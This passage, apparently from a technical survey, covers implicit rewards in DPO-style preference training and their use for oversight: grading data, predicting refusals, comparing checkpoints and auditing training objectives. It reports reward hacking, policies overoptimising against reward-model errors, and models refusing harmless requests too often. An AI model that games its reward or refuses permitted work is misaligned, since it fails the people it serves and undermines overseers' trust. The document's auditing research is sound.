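SimPO's reward still agrees with per-token likelihood when the target margin is removed. In the Mistral-Base setting, removing the margin cut SimPO's lead over DPO from 6.4 points to 1.7, so most of the lead there depended on the margin. In the Instruct setting, the lead fell only from 5.3 points to 4.1.

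Length control could account for much of SimPO's remaining advantage over DPO. Xiao and colleagues tested SamPO, a version of DPO that computes the reward from a random subset of tokens to reduce the influence of length. SamPO keeps the reference model, so it doesn't guarantee that reward and likelihood agree. With Mistral-Base, it scored 22.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.9 for ordinary DPO and 20.0 for SimPO. At least in this setting, a length correction alone was enough to match SimPO.

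Tuning may also contribute. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and found this crucial, but tuning can favour the method with more useful hyperparameters to adjust. On OLMo, Im and colleagues got SimPO's best results with the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ they tried, which suggests that SimPO was poorly suited to that model.

### Weakening the reference model gradually

The $\gamma$-scaled loss of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, changes the influence of the reference model without adding length normalization or a target margin. Its reward is $\beta(\log\pi-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$. When $\gamma=0$, this reward always ranks responses in the same order as their total likelihood.

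Repeating the earlier derivations with this loss shows that a policy ranks the rice pair correctly when its loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$, where $c=10$ is the reference model's error. If 70 percent of raters prefer the warning, a perfectly trained policy has a likelihood margin of $8.47-10\gamma$ at $\beta=0.1$.

| $\gamma$ | Loss at which the two answers tie | Likelihood margin after perfect training |
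|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | +8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | +3.5 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.31 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −11.5 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only at $\gamma\ge1.25$. If the mismatch between reward and likelihood were the main obstacle to better text, lowering $\gamma$ should improve both together. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that correcting the likelihood ranking is enough to improve generation.

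The other way to correct the ranking is to keep the reference model and lower $\beta$. For the rice pair with 70 percent agreement, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.085. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves a similar result for ranked lists of responses. Meng and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ helped with Mistral-Base, but that a large $\beta$ worked better in some other settings.

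### Training on prefixes of equal length

Xiao and colleagues use the term *reward-generation gap* for a broader problem than disagreement between two rankings. A model generates text from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it, but the DPO and SimPO rewards weight early and late tokens equally. Their method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then applies the usual loss.

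Each label compares two complete responses, so truncating them could make the label wrong. Xiao and colleagues had models complete the truncated responses and scored the results with an explicit reward model. The original order stayed the same in 91.4 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the setting. The method would be less suitable for maths solutions, where the final answer may decide which response is better.

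POET could also reduce the mismatch when length causes it. Cutting answer A from 40 tokens to 26 would raise its reference log-probability from −60 to about −39, if the log-probability is spread evenly over the tokens. The reference margin would rise from −10 to +11, so any positive reward margin would guarantee a correct likelihood ranking.

With Mistral-Base, adding POET to DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 11.8 points, from 12.9 to 24.7 percent. SamPO, which corrects for length without favouring early tokens, raised it by 9.5 points. Length correction can't fully explain POET's gains, though, because POET also raised SimPO's score from 20.0 to 24.2 percent, while SamPO slightly lowered it.

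POET didn't help everywhere. DPO's Arena-Hard score for Llama-3-Instruct fell from 36.3 to 29.1 percent as responses became shorter. In another Llama setting, SimPO lost 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. Xiao and colleagues attribute that loss to wrong labels caused by truncation, since only 93.8 percent of the pairs in that setting kept their order. But the rate was even lower, at 91.4 percent, in the Mistral-Base setting, where POET helped both methods.

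The largest improvement was in safety. After training on pairs whose chosen response was the safer one, Mistral-Base responded safely to 45.2 percent of harmful requests with DPO alone and 82.1 percent with DPO plus POET. Early tokens matter especially here because a refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its first few words.

### Larger margins for misranked pairs

Deng and colleagues' method, AMaPO, keeps SimPO's reward but gives each pair its own target margin. It addresses the problem that Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction, in which training loses interest in a pair before the likelihood ranking is correct. If $m$ is the pair's reward margin, and $\bar m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the training batch, the method first computes

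$$a=\max\left(\frac{\bar m-m}{s}\,\bar m,\;0\right)$$

The target margin is $\beta e^{a}$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and $\beta$ is 3. A misranked pair with a margin of −1 gets a target of about 8.2, which raises its weight in training from 0.73 to almost 1. A pair above the mean gets a target of zero. The formula works as intended only when the batch mean is positive, because when the mean is negative, pairs above it get the positive target.

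AMaPO scored 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. With Llama-3-Base, its accuracy on RM-Bench was 58.6 percent, compared with 56.9 for SimPO and 54.6 for DPO. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, AMaPO's accuracy was only 25.4 percent, so the ranking still mostly followed style.

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, higher ranking accuracy did not always come with better alignment, although they treat it as the key to alignment. With Mistral-Base, the baseline α-DPO was more accurate than SimPO on RM-Bench (58.4 percent to 56.5) but had a lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate (17.2 percent to 21.5). The benefit of the adaptive margin is also uncertain. Removing its scaling steps reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score with Llama-3-Base from 26.3 to 20.7 percent, but with Llama-3-Instruct the simplified version did slightly better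 than the full method.

### Normalized rewards

Some methods try to make the implicit reward better behaved without making it equal to a likelihood. To reduce likelihood displacement, Im and colleagues add a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two responses:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

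The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The two outcomes described earlier for the rice pair had the same DPO loss, although answer A became more likely in one and less likely in the other. The penalty is about $0.001\lambda$ in the first case and $0.021\lambda$ in the second, so their total losses now differ.

The resulting method, N-DPO, also normalizes DPO's reward by length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.7 to 25.0 percent. DPO lowered the model's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. In an ablation, the penalty improved win rates beyond what length normalization achieved alone. Adding the penalty to SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score slightly for two models and raised it for OLMo.

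N-DPO's reward also agreed with preference labels more often in five of six comparisons on Llama and OLMo. The largest gain, from 68.2 to 75.0 percent, was on a dataset not used in training. These results are some of the better evidence that changing the objective can improve both the policy and its reward.

Preventing displacement alone isn't enough. Im and colleagues also tested two methods that directly increase the chosen response's likelihood, and both scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models, possibly because displacement strongly affects only a few tokens. For Llama, most tokens' log-ratios stayed between −2.5 and 2.5 after DPO, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. N-DPO reduced these extreme drops and left the other tokens' log-ratios mostly unchanged.

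### Distilling an explicit reward

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train an explicit reward model first and then make the implicit reward copy it. With $r$ for the explicit reward and $\hat r$ for the implicit one, the loss on two responses is

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

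Fisch and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one-sided labels, some policies that minimize DPO's loss give almost no probability to any response in the data, chosen or rejected. DPO's margins can grow without limit, whereas distillation from a reward model gives each pair a finite target. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the best policy under the distillation loss is the same as under RLHF with that reward model.

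The method gives the implicit reward a better target, but it doesn't make the likelihood agree with the implicit reward. If the explicit model rates the warning 0.6 higher, the rice policy already has zero loss, even though its likelihood margin is −4. The loss would also be zero if both answers had become less likely. In a "pessimistic" version, Fisch and colleagues add a penalty on the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, which discourages the policy from making responses the reference model would write very unlikely.

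They tested these methods on summaries, using training sets in which the share of pairs where the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Distillation, particularly the pessimistic kind, did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. The main benefit was therefore resistance to a misleading link between length and preference, not closer agreement between reward and likelihood.

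### What the reference model was holding in place

SimPO obtains agreement by removing the reference model, which also removes a restraint on the policy. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, study that cost by deriving SimPO's reward from a different reinforcement learning objective. Instead of penalizing distance from a reference model, it rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability:

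$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward equals $\alpha\log\pi$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO's derivation would give the same result if the reference model assigned every response the same probability. Length normalization and the target margin don't follow from the derivation, but Meng and colleagues added them because they worked.

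The KL and entropy objectives have different effects when the policy produces nonsense. Suppose a 40-token piece of nonsense has a log-probability of −56 under the policy and −300 under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 24.4 from its reward, while the length-normalized entropy term used in the experiments adds 0.14 and does not pull the policy back towards ordinary text.

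Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with online reinforcement learning, so the policies learned from their own samples. With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes overoptimized at that rate, exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized at rates 10 and 20 times lower, and no version of it beat the supervised model it started from. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a lower rate, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus.

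These were single runs on one task, and the three model sizes didn't follow a consistent trend. But a further test suggests the entropy bonus contributed to the failures. When the researchers reversed its sign, the smallest model trained stably at the higher rate, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed.

SimPO avoids this collapse in its usual offline form, probably because it trains on a fixed set of responses, usually with a small learning rate, and because the target margin limits how strongly it keeps separating pairs that are already far apart. Meng and colleagues measured a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model and saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they acknowledge that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

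Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the reference model in offline DPO may mainly supply a margin for each pair, much like SimPO's fixed margin. They observed that the reference margins stayed in a fairly narrow range during training, but they plotted batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs. Individual margins in the Llama model that Yang and colleagues examined had a standard deviation of about 47, and a single fixed margin can't reproduce differences of that size.

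## Using implicit rewards to oversee models

People who oversee language models might use an implicit reward to grade text, to predict how a model will behave, or to infer what objective it was trained on. For grading, the reward only has to agree with trustworthy labels on the responses being graded, even if the policy it was extracted from rarely writes the responses that score highly. Predicting behaviour requires a link between the reward and what the policy samples, and that link is often weak. Inferring an objective is harder still, because several objectives can produce the same behaviour.

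### Grading responses and choosing training data

One way to test a grader is to let it label new training data and see whether the next model improves. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DICE. A DPO-trained policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and scores them by its own implicit reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair. Another round of DPO then trains on these pairs, with the current policy as the new reference model.

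DICE lowers a response's implicit reward by a penalty per character, set so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. It can also mix the new pairs with some of the original pairs to limit the damage from wrong labels. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Method | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-3-8B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 18.2 |
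| Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Two rounds with the model prompted to judge its responses | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| One round of DICE | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Much of DICE's gain came from its corrections. Without either of them, one round raised Zephyr's win rate only from 12.7 to 13.3 percent, whereas adding the length penalty alone brought it to 18.9. Under the uncorrected reward, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. This could easily happen because the implicit reward measures how training changed the policy. If the first round of DPO made the policy wordier, the log-ratio favours wordy responses, and the next round makes the policy wordier still. Lin and colleagues' one-point gain from an implicit reward, described earlier, is close to what DICE achieved without its corrections.

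Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared the implicit reward's labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of the policy's own responses. The labels matched on 69.8 percent of the pairs. The figure was 62.4 percent for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6 percent for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards ranked a policy's own samples no better than guessing.

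The choice of pairs may explain some of the difference. The 500 pairs came from DICE's own dataset, so each contained the best and worst of 16 responses according to the length-adjusted implicit reward. Such pairs are easier to rank than two random samples, and they favor the implicit reward because they are guaranteed to have a large gap in that reward but not in the explicit models' scores.

The improvement stopped after three rounds. The policy and its grader come from the same training, so the original pairs are DICE's only outside source of correction. Chen, Liu and colleagues warn that a badly trained implicit reward could make the process collapse.

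Another use of the reward is to discard data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used an existing DPO model and its reference to compute the reward margin of every pair in a dataset. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins and trained other models on them. The table compares this selection with a random 10% and with the full dataset. The first three columns of results give the accuracy of explicit reward models on RewardBench, and the last three give DPO policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in percent.

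| Dataset | Accuracy, random tenth | Accuracy, smallest margins | Accuracy, all data | Win rate, random tenth | Win rate, smallest margins | Win rate, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 71.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

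Selecting by margin beat random selection every time. It matched or beat the full dataset for training policies, but for training reward models it did so on only one of four datasets. With the Skywork data, accuracy on the Reasoning section fell from 83.5 percent with all the pairs to 61.4 percent with the selected ones. A random tenth of Skywork also produced a better policy than the full dataset, so some of the policy gain on Skywork came from training on fewer pairs.

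Qi and colleagues justify the method by pointing out that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small margins. But that weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, and they compute the margins with a different model. At the start of DPO, all pairs have equal weight.

The derivation also sets aside negative margins, but the selection rule takes the most negative ones first. If the scoring model ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin. Some of these pairs will be difficult but correctly labelled, others will be mislabelled, and the reward doesn't show which are which. The method worked on these four datasets, but on a dataset with many labelling errors it could select mostly mislabelled pairs.

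*Contrastive decoding* uses the log-ratio to steer generation. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) applies it to a small model to produce training text for a larger one. For each possible next token, let $p_{\text{after}}$ be the probability that the small model gives it after preference training, and $p_{\text{before}}$ the probability that it gave before. The method scores the token by

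$$\log p_{\text{after}}-(1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{before}}$$

At $\alpha=1$ the score is the ordinary log-probability, and at $\alpha=0$ it is the log-ratio alone. The method excludes tokens that the trained small model considers much less likely than its top choice, because otherwise a nonsense token could score highly from a large ratio between two tiny probabilities. The method then fine-tunes the larger model on the resulting text before training it with DPO, using the small model's text as the chosen responses and the larger model's own samples as the rejected ones.

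The table gives the average of four scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for two larger models, each trained with text from a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the small model's ordinary samples | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning on contrastive samples | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning on contrastive samples, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

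The two middle rows isolate the effect of contrastive decoding, which added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. This benefit depends on a mismatch between the small model's implicit reward and its behaviour. If the model already wrote the responses that its implicit reward favours, its ordinary samples would have worked just as well. The larger models improved most with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5, where ordinary likelihood also counted, rather than near $\alpha=0$, where the implicit reward was highest.

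An implicit reward can also grade parts of a response, because it is a sum of one term per token. Gao and colleagues got much better at detecting errors in the steps of maths solutions by training the reward on partial solutions, as described earlier. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extracts a reward for each token from models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, then uses it for further reinforcement learning. It proves that, under standard assumptions, such fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Token-level rewards need their own validation, because the total for a response can be correct even if it is divided wrongly among the steps.

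### Predicting whether a model will refuse

Lambert and colleagues suggest RewardBench as a quick check of a candidate model's safety behaviour, especially for DPO models. They reason that a DPO model needs no further reinforcement learning, so the model that supplies the reward is also the finished policy. They describe three patterns in the Safety section, and three DPO models illustrate them here. Each number is the percentage of pairs on which the implicit reward favours the desired response.

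| Model | Refusing dangerous requests | Refusing offensive requests | Answering harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 92.4 |

Based on the scores, Tulu appears balanced, Qwen likely to refuse too often, and Zephyr likely to comply too readily. In their main results, Lambert and colleagues don't compare these scores with how often the models refuse when sampled.

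A hypothetical example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose a model refuses a particular harmful request 5 percent of the time before preference training and 30 percent afterwards. The log-ratio is $\log(0.30/0.05)=+1.79$ for refusing and $\log(0.70/0.95)=-0.31$ for complying. The implicit reward is higher for refusal, so the benchmark would record a success even though the model still complies with the request 70 percent of the time.

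The table applies the same calculation to other refusal rates.

| Refusals before | Refusals after | Log-ratio for refusing | Log-ratio for complying | Reward prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | +1.79 | −0.31 | Refusing |
| 5% | 90% | +2.89 | −2.25 | Refusing |
| 95% | 90% | −0.05 | +0.69 | Complying |
| 95% | 99% | +0.04 | −1.61 | Refusing |

The models in the second and third rows refuse equally often, but one passes the benchmark and the other fails. The model in the first row complies most often and passes.

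These calculations treat refusing and complying as single options, but a benchmark pair contains one particular refusal and one particular harmful answer. The probabilities of those two responses can change differently from the overall refusal rate. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse, the average reward margin rose while the models refused less often.

Safety scores might still correlate with refusal rates across many models, because safety training would tend to raise both, but confirming this would require sampling from the models. Even a strong correlation would leave exceptions, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is one of the exceptions.

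### Comparing checkpoints

The sign of the reward margin shows the direction of change, which can help a developer find out what a dataset taught a model. Lambert and colleagues compare two versions of Zephyr-7B whose training differed only in how the developers filtered the preference data. The earlier version scored 74.3 percent on Safety and the later one scored 61.0 percent. Lambert and colleagues attribute the drop to removing refusals from the data.

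An evaluator comparing checkpoints has to use the original model as the reference to measure the total effect of training, and the previous checkpoint to detect a recent regression. Suppose one round of training raises the refusal rate from 5 to 30 percent and the next lowers it to 20 percent. Relative to the original model, the final checkpoint has a log-ratio of +1.39 for refusing and −0.17 for complying, which looks like an improvement. Relative to the previous checkpoint, the log-ratios are −0.41 and +0.13, which show the decline.

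Log-ratios can also reveal changes in events too rare to show up in samples. If training raises the probability of a specific dangerous response from one in a billion to one in ten million, its log-ratio is +4.6, but a thousand samples would almost certainly not include it. The response is still rare, but the log-ratio could prompt a developer to test related requests before the next round of training.

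In principle, the sizes of the log-ratios contain more information than their signs. Let $p$ be the original refusal rate, $a$ the log-ratio for all refusals together and $b$ the log-ratio for everything else. The new probabilities must add up to one, so

$$p\,e^{a}+(1-p)\,e^{b}=1,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{1-e^{b}}{e^{a}-e^{b}}$$

With $a=1.79$ and $b=-0.31$, the formula gives the original rate of 5 percent, and multiplying by $e^{a}$ gives the new rate of 30 percent. But the formula requires log-ratios for whole categories of response, and a benchmark pair provides them for only two strings. Estimating them for categories means sampling responses, so it is usually simpler to sample from the trained model and count the refusals.

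### Inferring the objective behind a model's training

An auditor may want to know what objective a model was trained on, for example whether training rewarded good answers or just long ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argued for learning a reward function separately from the policy, partly because this makes the objective easier to examine. A developer can then check whether the reward captures what people want and, separately, whether the policy follows the reward. The second check is uninformative for an implicit reward, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

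Leike and colleagues call a failure of that second check a *reward-result gap*, which they define as the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the policy. The gap can arise when rewards are too sparse or badly scaled, when training stalls, or when the system explores too little. A policy can therefore behave badly even if its developers gave it exactly the right reward.

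In the refusal example, suppose a developer uses RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ with a reward model that scores refusing 1.0 higher than complying. The optimal policy's log-odds of refusing would rise by 10, and it would refuse about 99.9 percent of the time. The actual policy reaches only 30 percent, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds, so its log-ratios imply a reward difference of 0.21. The reward-result gap on this comparison is 0.79. An auditor who sees only the policy can't tell whether the developer chose a weak reward for refusing or a strong one that training failed to instil.

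The log-ratio recovers the training reward only if training reached the optimum. Even then, it gives only a score for each possible response. To conclude that training rewarded honesty or length, an auditor must generalize from those scores, and more than one generalization may fit. Some researchers have therefore trained a separate, simpler reward model to explain how a tuned model's responses differ from the original's.

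### How researchers validated recovered rewards

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. They then fitted a linear reward on top of a frozen language model so that the reward scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89 percent for the 410-million-parameter model.

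As a further test, they trained new models with the recovered rewards. The table shows the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | With the original reward | With the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The original reward barely changed the larger model, so a similarly small change with the recovered reward is weak evidence that the two rewards are alike.

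With this method, the auditor must also decide in advance to look for toxicity, because the training examples contrast toxic with non-toxic text. The method can test a suspicion about the objective but is less suited to discovering an unexpected one. The recovered reward depended on the quality of the original training, and when that training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 percent.

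Eight of the rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered from the smaller model classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some heavily penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. This variety is a problem for auditors, who can't tell which reward produced the behaviour from how well each one classifies text. The researchers regard it as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their task.

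Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor*. They infer a probability distribution over possible rewards, each a weighted sum of text features. To do this, they use the Bradley-Terry model and treat the tuned model's response to each prompt as preferred to the original model's. They check whether the distribution narrows as they add rounds of data. They also insert irrelevant keywords into prompts. This should make a sound reward less certain, but a reward that relies on a shortcut may become overconfident.

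A narrowing distribution is weaker evidence than it seems. In their model, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so at the best fit, each new round of data can only reduce a weight's variance or leave it unchanged, even if the new data contradict the old. The distribution could also narrow around the wrong answer if the features don't capture the real objective.

In their other, more informative test, Bou and colleagues trained the original model with the inferred reward and report that toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. They also applied the framework to a model trained for helpfulness.

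The recovery method in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to extracting an implicit reward. It trains a neural network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. The best possible classifier gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so with enough data and capacity the network's score approaches the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. An auditor can therefore estimate an implicit reward without access to either model's probabilities, but still needs samples from the tuned model and the right original model.

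Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The recovered and known rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84 to 88 percent of pairs.

The researchers then trained new policies with the recovered rewards, using the same starting model and settings as the original training. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to those of the original tuned models between 45.8 and 49.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. This is good evidence that the recovered rewards can reproduce the behaviour under those conditions. It doesn't prove that they are the original rewards, because different rewards can lead to similar policies.

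In their most useful validation, they changed a model using what they learned from the recovered reward. They split the reward into features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. For a model that refused too often, they found 19 such features, including stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Further training with a penalty on those features reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent.

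This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two scores because the researchers used the recovered reward to identify a cause they could act on, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a failure, so it is of limited use for finding failures that nobody has noticed. In a real audit, the original reward may also be unavailable for comparison.

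### Checks before relying on an implicit reward

Anyone who publishes an implicit reward should name the exact reference checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues found that using the wrong one can reduce accuracy to chance. If the documentation is unclear but the training pairs are available, an evaluator can compute reward accuracy on them. That accuracy should be well above 50 percent, since DPO directly increases the reward margin on those pairs. A score near chance suggests the wrong reference model, a mistake in the code, or training that had little effect.

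Evaluators should report both the reward ranking and the likelihood ranking, and the share of pairs on which they differ. In the refusal example, the reward margin is positive but the likelihood margin is $\log(0.30/0.70)=-0.85$, so the model has not changed enough to make the desired response the more likely one. For longer responses, evaluators should also state whether the likelihoods are totals or averages per token.

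Each important comparison needs several wordings of both answers, because an implicit reward's preference can reverse when only the wording changes. A developer who plans to grade responses with the reward should also test it on responses from the same source. If it will grade a policy's own samples, for example, the developer should collect independent labels for random pairs of those samples. Pairs selected using the reward itself, like those in the DICE comparison, can make it look more accurate than random pairs would.

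An evaluator who wants to make claims about behaviour has to sample from the policy, using the prompts and settings that users will encounter. If a model refuses in 30 percent of 300 independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If it never complies in 300 samples, the true rate of compliance could still be about 1 percent, so finding rare but serious failures takes many more samples or a targeted search.

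An auditor can also test a claim about the training objective by sampling from the model. Suppose the auditor concludes that training rewarded stock apologies rather than the refusal of harmful requests. The model should then also apologize and refuse when a harmless question contains an alarming word, as in "How do I kill a process on my computer?" The auditor can write down that prediction, sample the model's answers to a few hundred such questions, and then count the refusals.
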